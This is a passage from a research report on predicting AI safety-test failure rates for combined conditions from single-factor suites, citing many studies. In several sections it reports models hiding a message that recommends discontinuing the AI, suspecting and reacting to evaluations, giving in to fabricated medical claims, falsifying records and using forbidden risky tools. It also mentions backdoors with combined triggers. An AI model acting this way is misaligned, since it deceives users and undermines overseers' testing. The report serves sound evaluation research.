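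Neither source had data on the combinations, so the researchers built simulators to supply the true answers. For each system, they fitted two simulators, one a directed causal graph and the other a factor model. They then created 100 synthetic outcomes, each a noisy summary of the measured proteins or genes. The competing methods included two versions of the factor model, a directed graph, and XGBoost, a standard learning algorithm that predicted the outcome directly from the settings, with no information about structure. The table gives each method's average prediction error, scaled by how much each outcome varies, so lower is better.

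| Method | Sachs, directed simulator | Sachs, factor simulator | DREAM, directed simulator | DREAM, factor simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no structure | 0.043 | 0.414 | 0.025 | 0.174 |
| Directed graph | 0.014 | 0.408 | 0.017 | 1.337 |
| Factor model with regression | 0.105 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.185 |
| Factor model with reweighting | 0.051 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.769 |

On the Sachs data, the factor model had less than half the error of XGBoost when the simulator was itself a factor model. On the DREAM data, XGBoost did about as well as the better version of the factor model. The researchers note that it was practically indistinguishable from linear regression there, which adds the separate effects. The effects in the Sachs data were further from additive, so knowing the structure helped more there.

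A correct graph didn't guarantee a good prediction either. Every directed graph of this kind also implies a valid factor model, yet both factor models did worse than XGBoost on the Sachs data with the directed simulator. Their errors must have come from estimating the terms. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether real systems follow such graphs, because the simulators were built to follow them.

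A later study of human cells gives better evidence about real combinations. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) used experiments that activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. It trained several deep-learning models on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other half. All of the models had larger errors than a baseline that ignored interactions and added the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying ratios.

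Interactions were rare in these data. The researchers examined how 1,000 genes responded to each of the 124 pairs, and about 4% of the responses (5,035 of 124,000) differed clearly from the baseline's prediction. A method that assumes no interactions can therefore have a low average error and still miss every interaction. The deep-learning models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and were usually wrong when they did. A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the comparison as unsettled because such models do better on the measures used in newer benchmarks.

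A low average error is not enough for a safety evaluator, because if 4% of an assistant's combinations had strong interactions, they could account for most of its harmful outputs. There is also no particular reason to expect interactions between intent, domain and tools to be as rare as those between genes.

### Where the graph comes from

The theorems assume the graph is known. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues suggest getting it from expert knowledge, data or both, and warn that this is not straightforward. An expert has to judge which interventions act on the same part of a system. For example, an assistant's developer might know that a single classifier processes both the wording that reveals intent and the subject of the request, which would be a reason to draw an edge between U and D. A reason to leave out an edge is harder to find, because few parts of a language model are known to respond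 to one condition and not the others.

A developer can use data to remove edges, for example by starting with an edge between every pair of factors and removing those that make no detectable difference. But to justify removing the edge between intent and tools, the developer needs runs in which both change, such as cell 101. Removing an edge therefore saves runs only for larger combinations. For example, removing this edge in the general domain lets the developer predict cell 111 without running it. Tests may also have too little data to detect an interaction, so a missing edge could reflect a small sample. For interactions among three or more factors, Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues mention the option of leaving them out unless the data show evidence against simpler terms.

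Logs of real use can mislead such a search in another way. The University of Oxford notes describe a coin toss with two variables that always match it. A procedure that checks one pair at a time, holding everything else fixed, would find both variables unrelated to the coin, because once either is known, the other adds no information. The search could likewise miss links involving two fields in a usage log that always agree, such as "uses the API" and "has no system prompt". The notes show that this problem does not occur if every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

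The minimum set of cells can never show that the graph is wrong, because the graph fits those cells perfectly whatever their rates are. For the assistant, the edgeless graph has four unknown numbers, a baseline and three effects, and the one-factor suites supply four rates. The chain likewise fits its six cells perfectly. Checking an edge requires at least one run in a cell that the prediction didn't use.

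Some alternatives do not require a graph. *Synthetic Combinations* (2023) assumes that only a few interactions matter, without specifying which, and that the experiment's subjects resemble one another. It was designed for cases such as many people responding to combinations of treatments, and includes a case study on film ratings. For AI evaluation, the subjects could be successive models from one developer. The method would then need results for various combinations on the earlier models, and would work only if the new model resembled them.

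Any graph learned from data also depends on a form of the *faithfulness* assumption. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues explain that an independence found in the tested cells carries over to the untested ones only if the analyst assumes it does. That assumption can be wrong, as with a safe that needs two keys. Someone who tried each key separately would see nothing happen and conclude that neither has any effect.

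The prediction could be wrong in the same way for the assistant that either recognised misuse or missed it. In its one-factor suites, it missed possible misuse in 10% of benign requests, with or without tools. But when a malicious user asks it to run something, the command itself might reveal the purpose. If the assistant then missed only 40% of malicious requests instead of 80%, the true failure rate with both conditions present would be 24%, half the prediction. If having tools instead distracted it from a disguised request, so that it missed 95%, the rate would be 57%. The one-factor suites would give the same results in all three cases, even with the detailed record.

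## Where independence fails in learned systems

Developers can rarely justify leaving an edge out of the dependency graph by pointing to how a language model is built, so they need evidence from experiments that change several conditions at once.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They placed 23 language models in 11 simulated jobs, such as filtering a company's email or reviewing security alerts. Each job gave the model a chance to do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

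The researchers varied 12 factors, including whether the system prompt gave the model a goal, whether that goal conflicted with what the company wanted, and how much irrelevant content surrounded the task. They set each factor independently at random and collected 628,653 samples. They then fitted a logistic model without interaction terms, which is equivalent to a graph without edges, with a separate baseline for each pairing of model and environment.

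Where goal instructions or goal conflict clearly changed the rate for a particular model in a particular environment, they raised it in 92% of cases. Filler was less consistent. It raised the rate in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, made almost no difference in Google's and had mixed effects in OpenAI's. A developer therefore can't assume that an effect measured on another company's model will carry over to its own.

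The prediction formulas require an effect to keep the same size across environments, as well as the same direction. Goal conflict doesn't meet this requirement. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as misbehaviour. Without a goal conflict, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 practically never misbehaved there. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 53% of all its runs, and about three quarters of the runs included a goal conflict, so its rate with a conflict was near 71%. Because the rate without a conflict is almost zero, the odds ratio is enormous, and applying it in another environment would predict near-certain misbehaviour.

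In many of the failures to send the email, the model asked for clarification, which may be reasonable. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others where it was debatable whether the model had done wrong, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The effect of goal conflict thus depends heavily on the task, which supports an edge between goal conflict and task.

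The researchers looked only briefly for interactions among the 12 factors. They took one factor, whether misbehaving would achieve anything, and tested whether it mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was checking its actions, or when it had particular instructions about how to reason. They found no significant interactions and looked no further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than single-factor effects and to average out across models. This is weak evidence for leaving out edges. The factor they tested had little effect on its own, and interactions that cancel out across 23 models could still matter a great deal in the one a developer plans to release.

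In another check, the researchers ran the same configurations 30 times each, for selected pairings of AI model and environment, to estimate how predictable the behaviour was from the settings. The logistic model captured only about half of what was predictable, on average, even with extra factors specific to each environment. Interactions could account for some of the rest, but so could details the logistic model left out, such as which transcripts an AI reviewer happened to receive.

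### How the public runs could test prediction from separate suites

Järviniemi and colleagues published their transcripts, which anyone could use to check how well separate suites predict results under combined conditions. This would involve predicting the results of the other runs from the single-factor runs alone, then comparing those predictions with the actual results.

One-factor suites can't be imitated exactly because even the most likely combination of all 12 settings comes up only about once in 28,000 runs under the study's sampling plan, and no pairing of model and environment has as many as 10,000 runs. An analyst can instead choose two or three factors and let the rest vary.

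Take goal instructions and goal conflict in one of the email-assistant environments, where Llama 3.3 70B misbehaved in 51% of 7,170 runs. The sampling plan implies roughly these numbers:

| Goal instruction | Goal conflict | Expected runs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 197 | fit |
| yes | no | 1,595 | fit |
| no | yes | 592 | fit |
| yes | yes | 4,786 | compare with prediction |

The analyst fits a logistic model without interactions to the first three groups and predicts the rate in the fourth. The model should include the other ten factors, because averaging over them can create an apparent interaction. An odds ratio computed from averaged rates generally differs from the odds ratio within each setting. If all the rates were near 50%, the prediction would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, mostly because the first group is small.

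One such comparison would be weak evidence, but repeating it over many pairs of factors, models and environments would show how often the edgeless graph fails and by how much. Some of the data can't be used for this because it contains no misbehaviour to predict. GPT-5, for instance, misbehaved in 30% of its runs in one environment and in none of its 5,309 runs in the other ten.

The results would also apply only loosely to the hypothetical assistant, because none of the 12 factors is a malicious user and the researchers adjusted the environments until some models misbehaved.

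### An effect that reverses during a conversation

For some conditions, the crossed experiment already exists. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, studied medical sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false medical claim. They varied four factors:

- the role the user claims (physician, nurse, medical student or layperson)
- the evidence the user offers (none, one fabricated article, or fabricated clinical guidelines)
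- whether the false claim comes with the question or after the model has answered correctly
- whether the system prompt contains the verified answer

The researchers ran all 48 combinations on five open-weight models, with 500 questions and ten repetitions, for 1.2 million trials.

When the false claim came with the question, fabricated guidelines raised the rate at which the model gave in to the claim from 1.99% to 3.08%. When the user made the claim after the model had answered, the same guidelines lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%.

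Suppose an evaluator had measured only the first three of these rates and used them to predict the fourth. All four combination rules would have predicted an increase:

| Method | Rate with a late challenge and fabricated guidelines |
|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 9.7% |
| Adding | 9.8% |
| Odds ratios | 13.0% |
| Rate ratios | 13.4% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

Trials with a late challenge count only if the first answer was correct, so the events measured in the two settings differ slightly and aren't perfectly comparable. But the effect of the evidence is measured within each setting, and it still changes direction between them.

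The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Only Mistral-Small-24B and the DeepSeek model clearly show the full reversal between no evidence and fabricated guidelines. In Qwen2.5-72B, the guidelines raised the rate before an answer and left it unchanged after one. Still, the guidelines multiplied the rate by less after an answer than before one in all five models, so the interaction has the same direction.

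One possible explanation is that a model that has already answered the medical question may have more opportunity to notice that a citation is fake. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models. Evaluating the user and the evidence took up 24.1% of that reasoning after a late challenge, compared with 18.2% when everything arrived at once. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

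The other factors shifted the odds of sycophancy in the same direction in both settings, but not always by the same amount. Claiming to be a physician multiplied the odds by 1.83 in the first setting and 2.62 in the second. Leaving the verified answer out of the system prompt multiplied them by 4.93 and 2.30. Claiming to be a nurse had almost the same effect in both, with ratios of 1.18 and 1.23, so leaving out the interaction between that claim and the setting would add little error.

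*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a similar reversal in models that handle images. With a single message, appeals to authority produced more sycophancy than appeals to social consensus (45% against 40% on average), but under repeated pressure, social consensus had the stronger effect. Suites that test single messages are therefore a poor basis for predicting how the same conditions will affect a model in a conversation.

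### When the meaning depends on the combination

Language models respond to what a request means, and two conditions together can mean something that neither means alone. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) studies pairs of images and prompts that are harmless separately and harmful together. In one example, a user who feels very cold asks for the warmest spot to put their hands in, and the attached picture shows a fire. A suite of ordinary pictures and another of ordinary questions could each give a failure rate of zero, and no rule for combining those two rates would predict failures on such pairs.

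Independence can also fail when a model performs a harmless task on harmful text. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, paired 1,357 harmful passages with nine everyday tasks and ran all 12,213 combinations on nine models. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51.2% of the passages when translating them, but for 7.1% when writing new text on the passage's topic. A suite that varied the task but used only innocuous text would have missed this difference, because translating such text and writing about its topic are both harmless.

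The researchers conclude that risk depends jointly on the task and the category of harmful text. The riskiest combinations included translating graphic violence, and the safest included writing tasks based on hateful or harassing passages. However, this pattern alone doesn't show that task and category interact. Graphic violence was the riskiest category and translation the riskiest task, so the pair would rank near the top even without an interaction.

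There is clearer evidence that the effect of the task depends on the model. Switching from translation to a style-writing task lowered Qwen3's rate of harmful outputs from 95.6% to 2.1%, but Gemini-3-Pro's only from 61.4% to 41.4%. These figures are approximate because the automatic classifier that graded the outputs agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time.

Instructions can have the same kind of selective effect. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three kinds of misbehaviour in seven open-weight models. In one experiment, the researchers told the models to choose a wrong answer whenever the right one could help someone cause harm. Accuracy fell by 19.6 to 39.3 percentage points on questions about hazardous knowledge, but by at most 3.8 points on harmless ones. An evaluator who tried the instruction only on harmless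 questions would have concluded that it had little effect.

The definition of harm can also create an interaction, even when the model's output doesn't change. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model rated each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once with a profile of the user and once without. The advice scored about 5 without a profile, but about 3 when the profile described a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts and little support.

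For moderately vulnerable users, the score for health advice dropped by about one point, while the score for financial advice hardly changed. Adding up to five facts about the user to the prompt did not close the gap. The study was exploratory and relied on a judge that had not been validated against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact scores. Developers who define harm by its effect on the user therefore have a reason to connect the user's circumstances to the task domain, even if the model completely ignores those circumstances.

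### Combinations that safety training missed

Safety training is one reason failures can appear in combinations whose parts look safe. Developers train models on examples of requests to refuse, and a model may not apply what it learned to combinations unlike those examples. Chu and colleagues argue that training focuses on requests with an obviously harmful aim and on known jailbreaks. A request to translate a text into French resembles neither, even if the text explains how to bully someone.

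If gaps in training cause the interaction, more training should shrink it. Lee and colleagues built 1,400 training examples by pairing each of 700 images with two prompts, one harmless and one that became harmful only with the image. They then tested the models on a separate benchmark of harmful combinations.

| Model | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.3% | 69.5% |
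| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.2% | 73.7% |

The training also made the models refuse 6% to 7% of harmless requests, up from 0.2%. A modest amount of training greatly changed the combined rate, which matters for prediction because an interaction measured on one version of a model may disappear in the next. A new interaction may also appear if training covers a single condition but not its combinations with others.

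Someone who controls part of the training can also create an interaction on purpose by teaching a model to misbehave only when several trigger conditions occur together.

### Saturation and thresholds

A condition can't raise a failure rate that is already 100% or lower one that is already zero. This effect, called *saturation*, makes the same condition appear to have a large effect in one setting and none in another.

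In one example, Qi and colleagues had models fill in official-looking records, such as tax forms or a report of album sales, and sometimes replaced the correct filing rule with an internal rule that led to false entries. The internal rule raised the average rate of false records from 1.2% to 24.8% across 35 pairings of model and scenario. All seven models gave more false figures for album sales. In the other four scenarios, the rate didn't change for many pairings, almost all of which produced no false records under either rule.

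When a pairing shows no change, there may have been too few runs to detect one. In another experiment, the researchers added eight kinds of pressure, such as urgency, to a task where the model could use a risky tool. Most comparisons showed no change, but each had at most six runs per side. If the true failure rate were 10%, six runs would contain no failures more than half the time.

Saturation isn't the only reason for mixed results. A sentence stating a preference for a favourable outcome raised the rate of false medical claims from 37.5% to 45.3%, but lowered the rate of false claims about album sales from 88.7% to 81.5%. Saturation doesn't explain this drop, because the album sales rate still had room to rise.

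A threshold could produce a reversal of this kind. Suppose a model refuses requests that contain two or more warning signs but answers those with only one. Each sign alone might raise the rate of harmful outputs without triggering a refusal, while the two together would produce fewer harmful outputs than either alone. Conversely, a model might behave safely under one form of pressure but fail under two. One-factor suites can't distinguish these cases, because their tests never cross the threshold.

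### Tools change the system as well as the request

Malicious intent and a sensitive subject both reach the model through the words of a request, but adding tools creates a different system. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that an agent differs from the language model inside it in four ways.

An agent's inputs are longer and messier, with important facts scattered across emails and files. Its outputs become actions that change its surroundings and so affect what it sees next, as in the relay where the first agent's workspace influenced the second agent's violations. The software around the model also organises its planning and memory. The two researchers describe their evidence as preliminary, but any of these differences could change the effect of intent or domain.

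Tools also violate the factor model's assumption that the same outcomes are possible in every cell. A chatbot without tools can explain how to delete a database but can't delete it. If "harm" includes deletions, their rate without tools is exactly zero, so tools have no defined odds ratio for deletions. The developer can limit the prediction to harms possible in both settings, such as dangerous explanations. Harmful actions then need their own set of tests, with tools available in all of them.

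*The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses a design close to the hypothetical assistant's, testing all eight combinations of three two-level factors. The factors are pressure to reach a goal, a summary of earlier work that omits the original prohibitions, and access to a tool that violates them. Qi and colleagues report that the summary and the tool affected the failure rate far more than pressure did. One would also expect these two factors to interact, because forgetting a prohibition matters most when the agent has the means to break it.

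Qi and colleagues' experiment with a risky tool shows that a tool's effect can depend strongly on the domain. The models had to complete simulated tasks in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, using a normal tool and avoiding a risky one. When the normal tool failed permanently instead of briefly, use of the risky tool rose in 18 of 21 model-domain pairs and fell in none. In cybersecurity, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from never using the risky tool to using it in 42 of 102 runs.

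The researchers then made the risky tool easier to use by removing the details that a model had to supply.

| Domain | Models that used it more | No change | Models that used it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A developer who had tested the easier tool only in biology would have predicted the wrong direction of the effect for cybersecurity. Ping and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they put the verified correct answer in the system prompt. This cut sycophancy from 2.5% to 1.1% for general questions about a disease, but only from 3.6% to 3.1% for questions about treatment.

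### Suspicion of being tested

Every run in an evaluation suite is a test, so the condition "being tested" is always present. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, every failure rate the developer measures comes from a situation that doesn't occur in real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that a model believed or suspected it was being evaluated. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed such signs in 46% of 20,682 runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30% of 6,794. In most of the Opus cases, the model expressed doubt rather than certainty. The researchers found no clear cases among the models from other companies whose reasoning they could read, although they scanned far fewer of those models' runs.

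The rates differed widely between environments, ranging from 11% to 96% for Haiku and from 2% to 69% for Opus. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's also raised the odds of suspicion, at most roughly doubling them. Changing a factor like this can therefore affect behaviour both directly and by making the situation look more like a test.

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could hide a real interaction. Suppose a combination would produce harm in 40% of real cases. If the model suspects a test in half of the runs, the suite will measure a rate of 20%. If single conditions look more natural and arouse no suspicion, their measured rates will be accurate. The developer would then underestimate the interaction in real use, even after testing the combination directly.

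It is less certain how much models change their behaviour when they suspect they are being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues considered measuring this but found no strong evidence either way in their data. Qi and colleagues told models outright that they were in an evaluation. This lowered the average rate of false records from 32.4% to 25.4% in the version of the task with tools, but nearly all of the decreases varied between repetitions.

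In the risky-tool task, the announcement had an effect mainly when the normal tool had failed permanently. In that case, the rate fell in about three in five pairings of model and domain. When the tool was only temporarily unavailable, the rate rose in as many pairings as it fell. So even the announcement interacts with other conditions. The experiment may also understate the effect of being tested, because some models could have suspected a test without the announcement.

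### Evidence that most interactions are small

Some pairs of conditions may interact only weakly. Combinatorial testing methods such as *TestifAI* assume that most failures involve only a few conditions, and some data on AI systems support a simple model of how conditions combine, at least for average failure rates.

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about pictures. They altered the picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and the question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, and tested all 400 combinations of a picture change and a question change. Each change appears in the same number of combinations, so under the adding rule the average loss of accuracy with two changes should be twice the average loss with one.

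| Model | Unaltered | One change | Two changes, predicted | Two changes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.67% | 38.58% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.67% | 66.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.29% | 67.28% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.96% | 72.96% |

The adding rule is almost exactly right for all four models, so there is no sign that picture and question changes generally make each other worse. Interactions could still cancel out within these averages.

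A low failure rate across combined tests can hide failures on many individual questions. Wan and Wang selected the questions that each model answered correctly in their original form and with each change made on its own. For the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, but 26% to 29% of these questions failed in at least one combination. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of maximum-strength changes, 11% to 14% failed in some milder combination. When the researchers reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so most of the failures were not random.

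Separate tests can thus predict an average rate well and still give little assurance about a particular request. For rare harms, even a small error in the average matters. The largest error in the table, 0.09 percentage points, is negligible for an accuracy near 39% but almost as large as the hypothetical assistant's baseline rate of 0.1%.

Wan and Wang chose alterations that preserve a question's meaning, and two annotators confirmed this for all 300 altered questions they checked. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise found that minor changes, such as rewording a user's instructions, had practically no influence. Changes in intent, domain or tools alter what a request means or what the system can do about it, so we can infer little about their effects from tests with blurred pictures and typing errors.

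### Which edges to draw for the assistant

For the hypothetical assistant, the edge between task domain and tools (D–C) has the best support, because the effects of the easier risky tool and the verified medical answers both depended on the subject. The experiments with hazardous questions and harmful passages also support an edge between intent and domain (U–D), although they varied instructions and tasks rather than the user's intent.

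The evidence on intent and tools (U–C) is less direct, because none of these experiments compared malicious and benign users with and without tools. Still, tools let an agent act, which is a plausible reason for an interaction, and the lack of a study isn't a reason to leave out the edge. A cautious developer would include it and run cell 101 as well, leaving only 111 to predict from the other seven cells.

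If the assistant will hold long conversations, their structure is worth treating as a fourth factor, with edges to the others until tests show they are unnecessary. Edges can more plausibly be left out for surface details, such as the date in a prompt or the names of formatting tags. Järviniemi and colleagues varied such details at random alongside the other factors and usually found small effects. This is stronger evidence than a small effect in a one-factor suite because it covers many combinations, though opposite effects in different combinations could still cancel out.

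## Testing the graph with a few joint runs and stating the result

The developer can't tell whether a graph is wrong from the cells used to fit it, so they should choose additional cells where one result will resolve a lot of uncertainty.

### Choosing which cells to run

The developer can choose joint tests in four steps:

1. Predict the rate in every untested cell under each plausible combination rule and graph.
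2. For each cell, multiply the gap between the highest and lowest predictions by the cell's usage share.
3. Run the cells with the largest products.
4. Drop the rules and graphs that the new rates contradict, add edges where necessary, and repeat.

The table applies the first two steps to the four one-factor rates, using the four rules and a graph without edges. The "disputed" columns show how many harmful outputs per million requests depend on the choice of rule. The clustered profile is the earlier one, with the added assumption that 20% of the other malicious requests and 20% of benign sensitive requests use tools.

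| Cell | Predicted rates | Share if independent | Disputed | Share if clustered | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.3% to 8% | 0.04% | 23 | 0.2% | 114 |
| 101 | 2.2% to 6% | 0.19% | 72 | 0.1% | 38 |
| 011 | 0.6% to 1.2% | 0.99% | 59 | 0.9% | 54 |
| 111 | 2.5% to 24% | 0.01% | 22 | 0.3% | 645 |

Cell 111 ranks last if usage is independent and first, by a wide margin, if usage is clustered. A developer who doesn't know which profile is right should probably start with 111, because the possible error is largest there. It also needs the fewest runs. Fifty are enough to tell 2.5% from 20% in cell 111, while telling 0.6% from 1.2% in cell 011 would take about 5,000.

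If a plausible graph has an edge that leaves a cell without a prediction, the gap for that cell is the full 100 percentage points. An evaluator who needs the rate in one cell should run that cell, even if few requests fall in it.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a guarantee for a similar procedure. It starts with a set of candidate causal models, runs an intervention for which they predict different results, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention within a resource limit. If the true model was in the original set, those predictions are all correct. In an experiment on image classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

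The guarantee fails if the candidate models don't include the true one. Some of the classifiers bypassed an internal unit that all the candidate models relied on, and the procedure could then certify wrong predictions without warning. Twenty randomly chosen checks refuted 69% of the certificates that covered this unit. The assistant's developer should likewise test some randomly chosen cells, including cells where every rule gives nearly the same prediction. Failure rates are noisier than the exact answers in this procedure, so the developer should discard a rule only if the measured result would be very unlikely under it.

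### What 50 runs in cell 111 can show

The adding rule predicts 2.5% for cell 111 and the odds rule predicts 20%. In 50 runs, the lower rate would produce about one harmful output and the higher rate about ten. Suppose the developer decides in advance to reject the adding rule if there are five or more harmful outputs. If the true rate is 2.5%, the chance of wrongly rejecting the rule is about 0.8%. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of wrongly keeping it is about 2%. A developer who is more worried about missing the high rate could use a cut-off of four, which raises the chance of wrongly rejecting the rule to 3.6% and lowers the chance of wrongly keeping it to 0.6%.

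The test works well because the two predictions are far apart. It would be poor at detecting a true rate of 8%, which would produce fewer than five harmful outputs more than half the time. Distinguishing the odds rule's 20% from the rate-ratio rule's 24% would take over a thousand runs.

If the developer finds ten harmful outputs, the measured rate is 20%, with a 95% range of 10% to 34%. That rules out the adding rule without interactions, but it doesn't show which conditions interact. The result fits both the odds rule with no edges and the adding rule with a strong interaction between intent and domain alone. The first predicts a rate of 7.6% for cell 110 and the second predicts about 20%, so 100 runs there would usually show which is better.

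The error rates assume that the 50 runs are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction for prompts that resemble one another:

effective number of runs = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of runs in each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With five groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 50 runs are worth only about 26. The developer should therefore write 50 distinct prompts instead of repeating five prompts ten times.

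### Predicting three conditions from tests of one and two

*TestifAI* is one of the most direct attempts to predict combined failures from simpler tests. The researchers altered images and sentences, for example by blurring a picture or adding typing errors, and gave each alteration a severity level from zero to five. They ran every test with at most two alterations and used the results to predict the outcomes of tests with three or four.

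The simplest prediction multiplies accuracies. If a model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate alterations, the prediction for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. This is nearly the noisy-OR rule, which also multiplies the chances of avoiding failure, but multiplying raw accuracies counts the baseline errors once for each alteration. One model in the study was only 82.2% accurate on unaltered images, so its predicted accuracy under three alterations that had no effect would be 55.5%. The fix is to divide each altered accuracy by the baseline accuracy, multiply the results together, and then multiply by the baseline once.

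To check whether alterations act independently, *TestifAI* proposes a chi-squared test on the results with two alterations. The test statistic is

sum over tests of (measured accuracy − predicted accuracy)² / (p × (1 − p) / N),

where p is the predicted accuracy and N is the number of inputs in each test. A large total means that the product predictions are too far off for chance to explain. If the pairs pass, the researchers treat combinations of three as independent too.

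When the alterations may interact, they use a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They train it on individual outcomes from tests with at most two alterations. With three alterations to combine, they run 91 of the 216 combinations and predict the other 125.

They tried the forest on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small images, detecting objects in driving scenes, reading traffic signs, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Overall, they report an aggregate error below 7% with 60% to 80% fewer model runs than testing everything. Skipping the combinations of three saved 58% of the runs. Stopping tests once their results settled raised the saving to 61.6% to 83% on the image tasks, but not on the language task.

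More than 90% of the errors for single combinations were within 10 percentage points, although this count includes combinations from the forest's training data. The largest error for a whole region was 10.9 points, in the most severe region, where all three alterations were at level three or above and none of the combinations were in the training data. The paper defines error as predicted minus actual accuracy but describes positive errors as underestimates, so it is unclear whether the forest overestimated accuracy there.

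These results support using tests of one and two conditions to predict average accuracy. For the same number of tests, running the simpler combinations first also gave lower errors than choosing combinations at random. But the researchers used some actual results with three alterations to choose the forest's settings, and a developer who has never run such combinations wouldn't have those results.

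A forest of this kind also can't predict a failure rate higher than the highest in its training cells, because its predictions are averages of the outcomes in those cells. If the assistant's rates followed the odds rule, a forest trained on the seven other cells could predict at most 7.6% for cell 111, where the true rate would be 20%.

### Why errors of this size are too large for rare harms

An error of five percentage points may be acceptable when a model is right 80% of the time. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand outputs, the same error is fifty times the rate. Predicting zero for every cell would give an error of only 0.1 points on such a harm but would be useless. For rare harms, the developer needs to know how many times too high or too low a prediction might be.

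The chi-squared test has a similar problem. *TestifAI* states that the test's approximation requires N to exceed nine times the larger of p / (1 − p) and (1 − p) / p, which is about 9,000 runs per cell at a harm rate of 0.1%. The early-stopping rule is also unsuitable because it checks results in batches of 100 and stops when they barely change. At this harm rate, it would usually stop after a few hundred outputs without having seen any harm.

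### When all the tests share one dataset

The chi-squared calculation assumes that each test uses an independent sample, but every test in the study uses the same images. A model may fail on a difficult image under many combinations, so their results are correlated and the total varies more than the formula assumes. This can make independent alterations look dependent. The predictions come from the same images too, so an unusually difficult set lowers both the predicted and the measured accuracy, which can hide a real interaction.

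Wan and Wang found this kind of clustering when they tested models on questions about pictures. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each alteration alone, the models failed about a fifth under at least two combinations of alterations. That was roughly five times as many as they would expect if failures were spread evenly across questions.

The product rule can be wrong even when two alterations act independently on every image, because some images are more difficult than others under both alterations. Suppose the model never fails on half of the images, which are easy, and each alteration makes it fail on 40% of the others. Accuracy is 80% with either alteration alone, so the product rule predicts 64% with both. The actual accuracy with both is 68%, because the model is right on all of the easy images and 36% of the difficult ones.

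The developer should still use the same prompts in every cell, so that differences between cells can't come from different prompts. But the uncertainty calculation has to account for the shared prompts. The developer can repeatedly draw a random sample of prompts, keep all the results for each prompt together, and recalculate the difference between the measured and predicted rates. The spread of those differences shows how much of the original difference could be due to the choice of prompts.

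### A triple that depends when every pair looks independent

Even a perfect test of every pair of conditions can miss a dependence among three. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four kinds of image, and we test the model with each image blurred, darkened or cropped. On the first kind, the model gives the right answer after blurring but not after darkening or cropping. On the second it is right only for darkening, on the third only for cropping, and on the fourth for all three. Suppose also that the model is right on an image with several alterations if and only if it is right for each alteration separately.

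Each alteration leaves accuracy at 50%. Any two together leave it at 25%, because the system gets only the last kind of image right under both. Independence also predicts 25% (50% × 50%), so every pair passes the test. With all three, independence predicts 12.5%, but the true accuracy is still 25%.

In a different dataset, three of the four kinds of image might each survive a different pair of alterations, while the last survives none. Accuracy with all three alterations would then be zero, but the accuracies with one or two would be the same as before, so no amount of testing with one or two could tell the datasets apart. Statisticians call this a *parity* pattern, because the number of alterations an image survives is always odd in the first dataset and always even in the second.

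*TestifAI* assumes that such triples are independent. This may be reasonable for blur and brightness, but a safety filter could easily respond to a particular combination of three conditions. The paper recommends running some tests with three alterations when there is reason to suspect such an effect. For the assistant, this means running cell 111.

### Covering arrays find failures but mix up their causes

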